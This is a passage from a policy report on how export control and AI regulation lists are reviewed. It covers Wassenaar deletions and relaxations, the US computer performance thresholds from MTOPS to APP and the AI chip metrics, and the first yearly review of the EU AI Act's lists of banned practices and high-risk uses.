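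Britain's timetable was similar. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) said that the 2025 changes should apply from early December 2026. An updated version, Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026), gave the exact date. The members were due to hold their next Plenary by then.

A removal that members accept at the first attempt takes about nine months from proposal to Plenary and roughly another year to reach national law, or about 21 months in all. A removal that needs the full three years of talks takes nearly four years. The shortest route through the CITES Periodic Review takes 39 months from the CoP that opens the review period. The Wassenaar figures exclude the time before a state makes a proposal, which may have been many years for the manufacturing data.

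## What the Wassenaar review has removed or relaxed

Wassenaar members delete a few lines from the dual-use list in most years and loosen or reword many more. Deletions are hard to count because a line removed from one entry can reappear in another.

### The tally

The Wassenaar Arrangement's yearly summaries list changes line by line. *Summary of Changes* (2015) shows ten deleted lines in the dual-use list, the 2017 summary shows nine, the 2018 summary three and the 2021 summary two. The chairs' yearly statements give examples of each kind of change but no totals. The table draws on both sources and omits 2016. Where it gives a range for removals, the lower figure excludes lines that the members probably moved or merged.

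| Round | New | Removed | Relaxed or updated | Clarified or reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3 lines | 8–10 lines | Some lasers | Whole section on encryption |
| 2017 | 5 lines | 6–9 lines | Computers, signal analysers | 37 definitions moved |
| 2018 | 5 lines | 2–3 lines | Lasers, infrared cameras, connected industrial devices | Underwater sensors, pre-1946 aircraft |
| 2019 | Emerging technologies | – | – | – |
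| 2021 | At least 6 lines | 2 lines | Computers, semiconductor lasers | – |
| 2022 | Supersonic flight, submarine motors | None named | Computers, lasers | – |
| 2023 | Equipment for making electronic components, noise reduction | None named | Signal analysers, converters | Sonar, optical sensors, encryption |
| 2024 | Sub-orbital spacecraft, metal powders | None named | Laser diodes, oscilloscopes | Controls for submersibles, directed energy weapons |
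| 2025 | None named | Temperature sensors, underwater vision and light systems | Lasers, cameras | Parachutes, ceramic composites |

The 2019 row comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain New Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2020), a US rule that dealt only with additions. The chairs' accounts for 2023 and 2024 are in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes* (2023) and *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024). The European Commission's *2024 update of the EU control list of dual-use items* (2024) and the change table *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) add some detail for those years.

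Six of the 24 deleted lines may not be real removals. Three, two from 2015 and one from 2017, left behind a pointer to another entry. Two more from 2017 belonged to an entry close to one that the members completely rewrote in the same round. In 2018 the members deleted a line on submersible vehicles while rewriting the line before it, which looks like a merger. The deletion of manufacturing data in 2021 also left a pointer, for gas turbine engines, but it counts as a removal because the US government gave common commercial use as a substantive reason.

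The label "new entry" can also be misleading. The table treats one "new entry" from 2018 as a relaxation because it exempts encryption in connected industrial devices. In 2017 the members replaced flash memories and two other types of chip in one line with the broader term "non-volatile memories", so that deletion released nothing from control.

Even counting all 24 lines, the members deleted an average of only six per round from a list of more than 1,000 items. At that pace, deleting 1,000 lines would take about 170 years. But they also added at least 19 lines in the same four rounds, so deletions roughly kept up with additions. In CITES, additions far outnumbered removals in 2025. Line counts are a crude measure, since one line may cover a large industry and another a product that hardly anyone makes. Two of the lines deleted in 2017 covered mechanical high-speed cameras, which electronic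 cameras had long since surpassed.

Of the 24 deletions, 19 came early, in 2015 and 2017. The chairs' statements are not complete enough to show that removals then largely stopped until 2025. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2018 Outcomes* (2018) sorts the year's changes into new, clarified and relaxed controls and mentions no removals, although the members had deleted three lines. Some removals may therefore be missing for 2022 to 2024, which the table marks "None named". The evidence for 2024 is somewhat better, because the EU change table for that year's decisions lists no deleted control entry. The closest change it lists is the removal of one technical criterion for submersibles, an optical data link with a range of more than 1,000 metres.

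### Relaxations follow the market

Relaxations are impossible to count properly because the summaries often record only "parameter modified", without the old and new figures. Where they do give figures, lasers stand out. The members changed laser entries in six of the nine rounds in the table. They raised two laser limits from 10 watts to 30 and 50 watts in 2015, another from 500 to 1,000 watts in 2018, and the semiconductor laser limit in 2021. They changed laser entries again in 2022, 2024 and 2025.

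The 2018 chair attributed that year's relaxations to the "fast evolution of the civil market". The 2025 chair noted that car makers, shipbuilders and aerospace companies often use the lasers in question. The encryption exemption for connected industrial devices also served a large civilian market.

Much of the remaining activity does not change any licence requirement. In 2017 the members moved 37 definitions out of the general glossary and into the entries that used them. Some definitions later moved the other way. For example, the members defined extreme ultraviolet, the light used to make the most advanced chips, in a single entry in 2017, and the EU's 2025 update moved that definition to the glossary. These changes help licensing officers interpret the terms, but they inflate any count of updates.

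### The 2025 removals

At the Plenary of 3–4 December 2025, the members removed the entries for certain temperature sensors and for underwater vision and light systems. Of the statements for 2018 and 2022 to 2025, only the 2025 statement mentions removals, and it is also the only one that mentions no new controls.

The chair gave neither the entry numbers nor the dates of first listing. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page traces today's lists back to an appendix dated 19 December 1995, so an entry could have been on them for at most about 30 years, though it would have been controlled for longer if the members had inherited it from CoCom.

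Judging by the summaries of changes, the vision systems were probably covered by line 8.A.2.d, in the list's marine category. The members rewrote and shortened that line in 2015, when they deleted the one after it, and restructured it for clarity in 2018. If this identification is right, the line was on the list for at least eleven years, and national experts improved its wording twice in the decade before they judged the control pointless and removed it.

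The controls may once have had a purpose. The chair wrote that the items are "now deemed to have no military significance", which could reflect a change of view in 2025 or a fact that everyone had known for twenty years. Without knowing when the items lost their significance, nobody outside the Arrangement can work out the total delay before national law changed. Only the last part of that delay is on record, the year or so between the Plenary and the change in national law.

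Exporters could easily have missed what was removed. The Brussels Times presented the EU update as a tightening of controls and reported additions in chipmaking, advanced computing and 3D printing. AEB's guide for exporters also listed additions, and warned only in general terms that some goods might have come off the list. A company that makes underwater lamps would have had to check the legal text to find out whether they were still controlled.

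The United States applied the new controls of 2021 before that year's removals, and it had split the December 2018 decisions in the same way. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020), it published certain new controls on emerging technologies on 23 May 2019, less than six months after the decisions, and left the rest of the decisions until September 2020. Putting urgent controls first is a reasonable use of a small staff, but it delays the removal of entries that members have already agreed to drop.

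The next Plenary was due in Vienna in December 2026, with South Korea as chair. In late November the Arrangement's website still showed the December 2025 lists as current, and no results from the Plenary appear to have been published by 5 December.

### What Russia has blocked

As members of the Arrangement, Russia and Ukraine both have a veto. Brockmann and Héau, in *The multilateral export control regimes*, a chapter from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describe how this affected the 2023 round. Russia reportedly blocked US proposals to control certain quantum technologies. The Dutch trade minister planned to propose controls on advanced chipmaking equipment but expected that Russia might block them too. The members still agreed to add controls on equipment used to make some electronic components and to update those on high-performance electronics. Brockmann and Héau call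 that year's changes across all the export control regimes incremental.

The European Commission (2025) similarly wrote that the regimes had adopted only a limited number of changes in 2024 because Russia's behaviour had made agreement difficult.

None of these sources names a removal that Russia or anyone else blocked. This is only weak evidence that removals pass more easily, because the meetings are confidential and leaks depend on who has a reason to talk. An American official whose quantum proposal fails may want the public to know that Russia was responsible, while a delegation that fails to get a temperature sensor removed from the list has much less reason to publicize it.

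There are better reasons to doubt that the war stopped removals. In 2025 the members, including Russia, agreed on two groups of removals. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also includes Russia and works by consensus, and its governments narrowed a control on platinised catalysts in 2023 and limited controls on heavy water and nuclear-grade graphite to material for use in reactors. Russia also has little obvious interest in keeping old controls on anyone's exports. A member worried about what Russia might buy has more reason to object to a removal, although it can keep its own sanctions whatever the Wassenaar list contains.

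Political trouble in the Arrangement also predates the 2022 invasion. The UK government (2018), which chaired the Plenary that year, reported that members had failed to agree on a public statement for the fifth year running. Yet in three rounds from the same period (2015, 2017 and 2018), members deleted up to 22 lines from the dual-use list, so their disagreements evidently did not stop them from agreeing to remove outdated entries.

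SIPRI reports that members of the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological items and does not include Russia, both added and removed items in 2022. They deleted cholera toxin, for example. The Wassenaar chair named no removals for that year. One year and one example are too little evidence to show that a group without Russia removes more.

Speed would be a problem even without the veto. Brockmann and Héau point out that emerging technologies change so fast that an update can be partly outdated before members agree on it. By 2023, the Wassenaar members had been discussing some of these technologies for several years. A few officials and commentators, mainly American, have called for a new regime to replace or supplement the Arrangement, but they complain that it adds too little to its lists and hardly mention obsolete entries.

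### Where the blocked controls went

States that failed to get a control onto the Wassenaar list have put it into their own law. The EU did this on a large scale in November 2025. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* (2025), a law firm's briefing, says the EU added a "500 series" to its list for items that the regimes had not agreed on, and attributes the lack of agreement to the Russian veto. The EU change table shows 23 new lines in the series. They include quantum computers, cryogenic cooling systems, and lithography and other chipmaking equipment, so the series covers both subjects that had stalled in 2023. Only about three new lines in the same update seem to come from Wassenaar's 2024 decisions, one on a way of making metal powders and two on laser diodes.

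The EU states have a formal basis for this, because in May 2025 they told the European Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, including as Wassenaar members. The Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) describes these as commitments to control additional items uniformly. The September 2026 update added more items, including equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium and for cleaning single wafers.

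Some governments control additional items through national lists. Hogan Lovells names seven EU countries that do so. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains that the Commission published a new compilation of these lists in July 2026, which allows one member state to require a licence for an item on another's list. Britain has a national entry for chips suited to training AI, and ECJU's *Upcoming updates to the UK strategic export control list* (2025), a notice from the British export licensing office, announced a change to the entry's technical limits.

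Exporters now need to check controls beyond the Wassenaar list, and the Experts Group does not review those controls. If quantum computers of a certain size become ordinary products, the Wassenaar members cannot decontrol them by amending their own list, because the control is in EU and national law. It may be easier to remove from the EU list, since the Commission can amend that list without Russia's agreement. The Commission adopted six updates between September 2021 and December 2025. But a company that sells worldwide may need the same removal from several governments, each with its own timetable.

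Members cannot use national law to get around a blocked removal in the same way, so obsolete entries would last longer than missing ones even if members blocked additions and removals equally often.

### An encryption limit that expired

A single member can normally veto the removal of a control, but when the control has an expiry date, a single member can end it by refusing to renew it. The best-known example is the limit that members placed in 1998 on mass-market encryption, meaning encryption products on open sale to the public. The limit reportedly lapsed in 2000 because renewing it needed unanimity. If that account is right, the control ended after two years. Without an expiry date, removing it might have required the agreement of every member that wanted to keep it.

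In 2017 the members gave one aerospace entry a Validity Note that ran until the end of 2019, and extended the note on another until the end of 2020. In 2022, nine months after Russia invaded Ukraine, they "confirmed the validity" of controls on sub-orbital craft, lawful interception technology and digital investigation tools, probably because these controls also had expiry dates. Russia could presumably have ended all three by withholding its consent, but the controls stayed in place.

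In these documented cases the members renewed the control each time, so an expiry date seems to force a decision more reliably than it produces a removal. Most Wassenaar entries have no expiry date to force even a decision. The members choose which entries receive a Validity Note, typically the ones they are already unsure about, so old and uncontroversial entries, such as the one for underwater lights, are the least likely to have one.

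### An intrusion software entry that took four years to fix

In December 2013 the members added controls on intrusion software, which can enter a computer undetected and extract data or take over the machine. They wanted to restrict the trade in surveillance tools. But they also controlled the technical knowledge needed to develop such software, and security researchers objected that this could cover ordinary defensive work. A researcher who found a flaw in a foreign company's product might have needed an export licence to explain it to the company.

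The members corrected this in December 2017. They added notes to the control on technology covering "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response", and defined both terms, so that researchers would not need a licence to report flaws or help victims of an attack. They also added an exemption to the control on the software.

Narrowing the intrusion software entry took four years, with three Plenaries in between. Unlike an outdated laser limit, the entry was faulty from the start, and those affected complained loudly and in public. The change was slow because every member had to accept a new text, whereas one member could end the encryption limit by refusing to renew it. The narrower entry is still on the list.

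## How export limits on computers were raised as computers got faster

A limit on computer speed goes out of date faster than almost any other entry on a control list. The United States raised its limit seven times between 1993 and early 2002, and adopted a new measure of speed in 2006. The Wassenaar members have raised the limit several times since then but have never removed the entry.

### How officials measured speed

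In the 1990s the limits used composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Engineers calculated CTP from a machine's design rather than by timing the machine on real work. *Export Controls*, a 1998 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), noted that a higher CTP meant more raw speed but did not show how a machine would perform on a given task.

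Over time, CTP became a poor way to rank computers. It counted operations on short numbers, which cheap chips had begun to process in bulk for sound and video. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), this overstated the scientific computing power of ordinary machines by up to a factor of two. CTP also arguably understated the performance of vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and mattered most for defence work.

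In December 2005 the Wassenaar members replaced CTP with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), counted in weighted teraflops (WT). A teraflop is a trillion calculations per second on numbers with a decimal point. APP counts only additions and multiplications on numbers at least 64 bits long, the kind that scientific simulations use:

APP = the sum, over all processors, of operations per clock cycle × clock speed × weight

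The weight is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. The 0.3 is a rough estimate of how other machines performed relative to vector machines across a range of real applications.

A hypothetical but realistic server has 32 ordinary processors with 30 cores each. Each core runs at 3 billion cycles per second and does 32 operations per cycle.

- One processor does 30 × 32 × 3 billion = 2.88 trillion operations per second, or 2.88 teraflops.
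- With the weight of 0.3, that is 0.864 WT.
- The 32 processors together have an APP of 27.6 WT.

This server would have been just under the limit of 29 WT that applied until 2023. The next model, with 40 cores per processor, would have reached 36.9 WT and needed a licence. Under today's limit of 70 WT, a server of this type would not need a licence until it had 76 cores per processor. Vector processors with the same raw speed as the original server would count for three times as much, about 83 WT.

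### The limits and how fast they rose

From 1996 the United States sorted countries into four tiers. The most disputed limit was for Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India, Israel and Pakistan. The table starts with the general definition of a supercomputer, then gives the Tier 3 limit from 1996 to 2002, and ends with the Wassenaar limit. The early figures come mainly from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a history written for Congress.

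| Date | Limit | Machines that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | Many ordinary PCs by the end of the decade |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | – |
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS (military buyers), 7,000 (civilian) | Many new desktops by 2004 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 MTOPS (military), 12,300 (civilian) | Fastest ordinary desktops of 2004, almost |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS (civilian) | Clusters, before the change |
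| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS (all buyers) | Clusters, before the change |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | – |
| March 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | One company's 32-processor server in 2002, almost |
| April 2006 | 0.75 WT | Chinese clusters had comparable power already |
| December 2017 | 29 WT | 32-processor servers, about 2022 |
| March 2023 | 70 WT | Members expected it to last "a few years" |

The 1999 to 2001 dates are announcement dates. For example, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) put the level announced in August 2000 into the regulations that October. The date for 29 WT is the date of the Plenary that most likely set it. Wassenaar members also agreed on increases in 2009, 2013 and 2015.

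Between January 1996 and March 2002 the civilian limit for Tier 3 rose 27-fold, doubling about every 15 months. Ordinary desktops improved more slowly. An Intel 386 chip, first sold in 1985, runs at about 6 MTOPS, and most new desktops in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000, so their speed doubled roughly every 22 months. The limit stayed the same for the first three and a half years, then was raised five times in less than three years.

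The limit has risen more slowly since then. It doubled about every 29 months between the agreement on 0.75 WT in 2005 and the agreement on 70 WT in 2021. Chips are harder to compare over this period. The 2006 rule used a manufacturers' forecast of a 0.0384 WT chip by the end of 2007, and the servers approaching 29 WT in 2021 had about 0.9 WT per processor. On those figures, chip performance doubled about every three years. But the forecast was for a 4 GHz Itanium, which Intel never sold, so real chips started lower and improved faster, probably at about the same pace as the limit.

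The members have a separate limit for software and technology used to develop or produce computers. They set it at 0.04 WT in 2005, just above the chip's forecast performance. It has since risen 600-fold, to 24 WT in the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's list as amended in 2025. The limit for computers themselves has risen only 93-fold.

How long a limit lasted depended on which machines officials compared it with. The 1996 civilian limit could have stood for most of a decade before ordinary desktops passed it, but servers caught up sooner. When the Commerce Department raised the limit in 1999, it cited servers and workstations that manufacturers were producing by the million. The 29 WT limit lasted about four years before the largest commercial servers came close to it.

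Clusters, which are ordinary computers linked to work as one, made some limits obsolete before they took effect. A country that couldn't buy one fast machine could link many slower ones that didn't need a licence. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. A Commerce advisory committee had described such systems in May 1999, 15 months before the government announced a limit of 28,000 MTOPS.

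### The indexing clause of 1979

Section 5(g) of the U.S. Congress's *Export Administration Act of 1979* was meant to remove licence requirements as goods became "obsolete with respect to the national security of the United States". It let the Commerce Department write regulations that automatically raised performance limits every year. Goods below the new limit would come off the list unless another agency objected and the Secretary of Commerce agreed.

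Indexing requires someone to make the case for keeping an entry, rather than for removing it as in an ordinary review. But under the clause, regulations "may, where appropriate" provide for annual increases, so the department was free to do nothing. Congress later required yearly reviews of some performance levels and set deadlines for answering requests from industry.

A panel of computer experts was still asking for indexing twelve years after the clause became law. In the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), the panel complained that officials still defined a supercomputer by a fixed limit of 100 million calculations per second. It expected desktop machines to pass that limit within the year, which would increase the number of sites to police from a few hundred to tens of thousands, more than any agency could manage.

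The panel also suggested a relative limit, which would cover only a set percentage of the most powerful machines, as ranked by standard tests. This would avoid guessing how fast computers will improve. It also proposed that controls expire after a period based on price, with about ten years for a product costing $1 million or more and two years for one costing $4,000 or less. Agencies could appeal to keep a control.

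The president or the Wassenaar members decided each increase in the table, and none came from an automatic rule. This may be partly because the United States had agreed many of its controls with allies in CoCom and could not easily make those limits rise automatically on its own.

If the 7,000 MTOPS limit of January 1996 had been indexed to double every 18 months, it would have reached about 34,000 by July 1999, when the actual limit rose to 12,300, and about 118,000 by March 2002, when the actual limit was 190,000. Exporters would have gained earlier, but the government would have kept more control by 2002. These results depend heavily on the chosen rate, though, and a rate that suits one decade can be wrong for the next. The Wassenaar limit for computers has doubled only about every 29 months since 2005.

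Congress repealed this part of the 1979 Act in 2018, according to the title of the U.S. Code on *War and National Defense*.

### The waiting period of 1997

The other mechanism, which is still law, slowed increases. In November 1997 Congress ordered the president to justify any increase in the computer limit for Tier 3 countries and then wait before applying it. Congress was worried about weapons programmes. Russia had reportedly evaded US licensing to obtain 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons centre, and an American computer had been found at a Chinese military research institute.

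The law works through advance notice. An exporter must tell the Commerce Department before sending a computer above a set level to a Tier 3 country. If any of the agencies named in the law objects within ten days, the export needs a licence. The president can raise the level, but must first send Congress a report covering three subjects:

- how far other countries can supply computers between the old and new levels
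- all the militarily significant uses of computers at the new level
- the effect of those uses on US national security

The waiting period after the report was originally six months. Congress cut it to 60 days in October 2000, not counting days when either chamber is in its final adjournment.

At first, the wait delayed increases in the notice level more than increases in the licence limit. In August 2000 the licence limit rose to 28,000 MTOPS immediately, but the notice level stayed at 12,500 until February 2001. Until then, exporters still had to report machines that normally no longer needed a licence. More recently, the wait has delayed the whole increase.

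The 60 days have usually been a small part of the delay. Officials often took much longer to send the report.

| Wassenaar members agreed | Report reached Congress | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| December 2005 | 3 February 2006 | 2 months |
| December 2009 | 7 February 2011 | 14 months |
| December 2015 | 1 June 2016 | 6 months |
| December 2021 | 13 January 2023 | 13 months |

The 2011 date comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security and the 2016 date from the US rule *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary*. It is hard to tell how much of this time the justification took, because other list changes from the same Plenaries were often slow too.

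President Clinton said in January 2001 that he favoured ending the controls because no meaningful standard for them existed, but the 1997 law required him to keep them. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the law's requirements. The law also made it harder to change how computer speed was measured, since it was written in terms of MTOPS. The Commerce Department argued in 2002 that replacing MTOPS would require amending the law, but the government later adopted APP and reported the new limit to Congress under the existing law.

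### What the auditors found

GAO examined the case for the increases repeatedly between 1998 and 2006 and found it inadequate each time.

The 1996 increase relied heavily on a Stanford University study. In its 1998 testimony *Export Controls*, GAO challenged the evidence that foreign competition had made the old limit pointless. It found that Tier 3 countries could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers, and that US manufacturers reported no sales lost to foreign competition there. GAO later criticised the justifications for both of the 2000 increases because they covered only selected military uses and left out the effects on national security. In *Export Controls* (2001), it made much the same criticism of the January 2001 increase.

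The most detailed criticism concerned the increase from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. The government had told Congress that servers with 32 Itanium processors would be widely available from ten named companies by early 2002. GAO contacted all ten and reported in *Export Controls* (2002) that only Unisys was making one. Several of the others had no plans to, because they saw too little demand. The forecast had come from industry, and an industry group's letter had prompted the increase. Commerce could have checked the forecast with a formal study of foreign supply, but senior officials said they lacked the resources.

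The old limit also showed little sign of blocking trade. In 2001 the department received 16 licence applications for computers of at least 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15, six of them for China.

Defence officials told GAO that the new level had been based on the market and their view of what they could control, rather than on military uses. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98% of the Defense Department's own computing needs. The government argued that such machines were of little value to countries without the skill to use them, but it did not discuss China or Russia, which had that skill.

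The Commerce Department rejected the criticism and said it had reviewed the market thoroughly. The State Department accepted that the justification had gaps but said clusters had made high-performance computers impossible to control anyway. That is a serious argument, and GAO itself had called the control system ineffective in 2000. But a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had concluded that a cluster could not match a single high-performance computer. Clusters were also harder to run, because operators had no manufacturer's software and had to do much of the work by hand.

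In 2002 the United States raised its limit without the other Wassenaar members, whose limit was still 28,000 MTOPS, less than a sixth of the new American one. It kept the entry on its list but let exporters use a licence exception up to the higher level. It could do this because Wassenaar commitments are not legally binding. A large member can therefore sometimes relax a control in practice without consensus. State Department officials warned that acting alone might make later agreements harder.

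GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the report on the 0.75 WT limit, which was set under the new formula, also did not fully cover the three required subjects.

### Did frequent review work?

Raising the limits largely kept ordinary computers out of the licensing system. At least after 1996, officials raised them before most desktops reached the existing limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the increase to 70 WT to leave the number of licence applications unchanged, because the new limit was only keeping pace with the technology. Without such increases, banks and hospitals abroad would eventually have needed licences for routine database servers.

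Even so, officials overlooked some related figures each time they raised the main limit. In 2006, a rule on how quickly agencies must process licence applications still referred to computers of 500 MTOPS or less, which had not needed a national security licence for years.

The case against raising the limit is that a given level of computing power did not become less dangerous as faster computers reached the market. An Energy Department agency concluded in 2001 that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers, yet a year later the limit was 190,000 MTOPS. As ordinary computers improved, the government had to choose between controlling products it could not realistically contain and allowing exports of dangerous computing power, and more frequent reviews of the limit would not have removed that choice.

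MTOPS, a flawed measure, also stayed in use much longer than any outdated limit. The Stanford study concluded in 1995 that MTOPS was a poor basis for export controls and recommended limits based on militarily important applications, but the members did not agree to replace MTOPS until December 2005. In those ten years the United States raised the MTOPS limit six times. Raising the limit required only a new figure, whereas changing the formula required agreement on which machines mattered and how to compare them.

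The reviews therefore worked well for reducing unnecessary licensing but were a poor check on whether the entry still served its purpose. Using a single number as the limit made this more likely, because officials could easily see which computers were on the market but had much more trouble showing what a foreign weapons laboratory could do with them.

### Different measures for AI chips

APP is a poor measure of how well a chip suits AI. It ignores calculations on numbers shorter than 64 bits, which had inflated the old scores, but AI systems mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer. A chip can therefore be excellent for AI and have a low APP.

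When the United States began controlling AI chips in October 2022, it used a different measure, which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. Nvidia's A100 chip does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800. The A100's APP would be under 18 WT even with the higher weight for vector processors, well below the 29 WT limit then in force.

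A chip also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more to be covered. Nvidia responded with the A800, a chip for China with slower connections. In October 2023 the United States dropped the connection-speed test. It added a measure of performance density, which is processing performance divided by chip area, to stop buyers from getting around the limit by combining many smaller chips.

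The limit of 4,800 did not rise between 2022 and 2023, although Nvidia's newer H100 already scored more than three times as high. This may have been deliberate. Governments raised the computer limits so that common machines could be sold freely, but a government that wants to hold a rival at a fixed level of technology has a reason to leave the limit unchanged. The control then covers more of the market every year. Raising the limit in a review because the controlled products were in wide commercial use would defeat the control's purpose.

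The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) revised the chip controls again and added a control on the trained parameters of certain AI models. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the framework as defunct. The framework's withdrawal does not appear to have changed the performance measures adopted in 2023.

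APP is still used alongside them. The US rules reproduced by CustomsMobile in August 2026 require exporters to state a computer's APP when they apply for a licence, and AMD (2026) publishes APP figures for its server processors.

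## AI lists that already have a review clause

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires a yearly review of two of its lists. A California law requires the first yearly review of its definitions by January 2027. No scheduled review under either law has removed an entry. The largest AI developers also revise their own lists of dangerous capabilities.

| List | Who can change it | Scheduled review | Test for removal or relaxation |
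|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in the EU | European Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | Yearly | The use is no longer high-risk, and protection would not fall |
| Banned practices in the EU | Parliament and Council, by a new law | Yearly | None |
| EU limit on training compute | European Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | No fixed date | The limit must reflect the state of the art |
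| California's definitions | State legislature | Yearly from 2027 | The definitions must reflect technology, science and accepted standards |
| Developers' capability categories | Each developer | Every 12 months for signatories of an EU code | Each developer sets its own |

### The EU lists of high-risk uses and banned practices

Article 5 of the AI Act bans a few practices, such as recognising employees' emotions at work. Annex III lists uses that the Act treats as high-risk, in eight areas that include employment, law enforcement and border control. Companies may sell systems for these uses only if the systems meet the Act's requirements. Both lists mostly describe uses rather than capabilities, so the same model can be high-risk when it ranks job applicants and unregulated when it suggests recipes.

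The European Commission's *Article 112* reproduces the review clause. Once a year, the Commission must assess whether either list needs amending and send its findings to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. The Commission must first review the eight area headings by August 2028, and then every four years. The yearly duty lasts as long as the Commission has the power to amend the Act by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. That power runs until August 2029 and then renews automatically for five years at a time, unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

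The European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) summarises the tests in Article 7 for changing Annex III. To add a use, the Commission must show that the use falls within one of the annex's eight areas and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. To delete one, it must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that the deletion would not lower the overall level of protection under EU law.

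The second condition for deletion is hard to meet, because if the duties attached to an entry protect anyone, removing them lowers protection unless another EU law fills the gap. Neither condition mentions wide availability, which is one of the most useful arguments for removal in the Wassenaar Arrangement. The omission is reasonable for a list of uses, because a government can regulate how employers choose staff no matter how many companies sell hiring software.

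The Act gives no criteria for reviewing the banned practices, so the Commission developed its own. It asks whether a harmful new practice falls outside the existing bans and whether other EU laws also fail to cover it. Both questions are about adding bans, so the Commission cannot use them to identify obsolete ones.

### What the first yearly assessment found

The first assessment was due in August 2025. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU AI Act’s first review of bans, high-risk uses expected in fall*, reported that the Commission had postponed it until autumn to deal with more urgent work on general-purpose AI. The Commission missed that date too, and by March 2026 it was promising the report for April, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI Act’s bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*. It adopted the report on 20 May 2026, more than nine months late.

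The European Commission used the views of member states, a public consultation and a search of reported AI incidents as evidence. Most of the member states that took part saw no need to change the bans, and many said the same of Annex III. The few specific changes they suggested would all have lengthened the lists. For instance, one country wanted a ban on AI systems built to develop or spread malware, and another asked whether therapy chatbots should count as high-risk.

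The consultation drew 547 responses, including 150 from companies. Slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed further bans, and around 20% wanted additions to Annex III or questioned its headings. Most did not support removing anything. But the Commission counted respondents who skipped the question as satisfied with the lists, so some of the apparent support comes from people who gave no answer. Companies presumably wanted some entries removed, but the report does not identify any.

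For the third source, officials sorted 3,791 incidents that an OECD database had collected between January 2024 and May 2025. Nearly half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. About 1,100 (30%) deserved a closer look, and two thirds of those involved practices that were banned or might need to be banned. The Commission warned that the summaries were often too short to classify the incidents properly and that many incidents happened outside Europe.

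Incident records are better at exposing missing entries than obsolete ones. An incident that fits no entry suggests a gap, but an entry without incidents may be obsolete or may be preventing them. At the time of the search, the Annex III entries could not have been preventing incidents because their duties did not apply yet, so a lack of incidents could have been evidence for removal. The Commission declined to add AI tutors for independent learners partly because it had found no incidents involving them, but it published no comparable count of incidents for the uses already on the list.

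The report recommended no removals. Its main finding was that the existing bans did not cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It put several other subjects under observation, including AI companions and debt collection. The Commission and the member states thought it too early to judge nearly everything else. The bans had applied only since February 2025, without enforcement, and the duties for high-risk uses did not yet apply.

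A second assessment was due in 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published one by early December.

The formal procedure would let the Commission remove an entry much faster than the CITES Parties can. After the Commission adopts a delegated act, the Parliament and the Council have three months to object, or six if either asks for more time. But the first assessment took about a year from the first meetings with member states to the report. If later assessments take as long, removing a use that becomes obsolete just after one begins could take about two and a half years: a year until the next assessment starts, a year for its findings and up to six months for objections. Drafting the act would add to that time.

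### What the 2026 amendments changed

While the Commission was finishing its report, the Parliament and the Council were negotiating changes to the Act that the Commission had proposed in November 2025 as a simplification. These amendments, contained in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), became law in July 2026 and changed the lists more than the yearly assessment had.

- Two new bans cover the gap on sexual images and have applied since 2 December 2026.
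- AI in machinery moved to a part of Annex I, the Act's list of product safety laws, where most of the Act's own requirements no longer apply directly. This resembles a downgrade.
- AI features that only assist users or improve performance no longer count as safety components, unless their failure would endanger people. This is a relaxation.
- The duties for Annex III uses start in December 2027 instead of August 2026.

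The review contributed little to the new bans, because lawmakers and governments were already pushing for them in March 2026, two months before the report came out. The yearly assessment did not lead to the downgrade for machinery either, because it does not cover Annex I.

Annex III kept all its entries. Postponing its duties also weakens the next few reviews. The assessments for 2025, 2026 and 2027 all fall due before any company has to comply with the high-risk rules, so the Commission will have no direct experience of whether an entry is useful or burdensome. The 2028 assessment, four years after the Act came into force, will be the first to draw on such experience.

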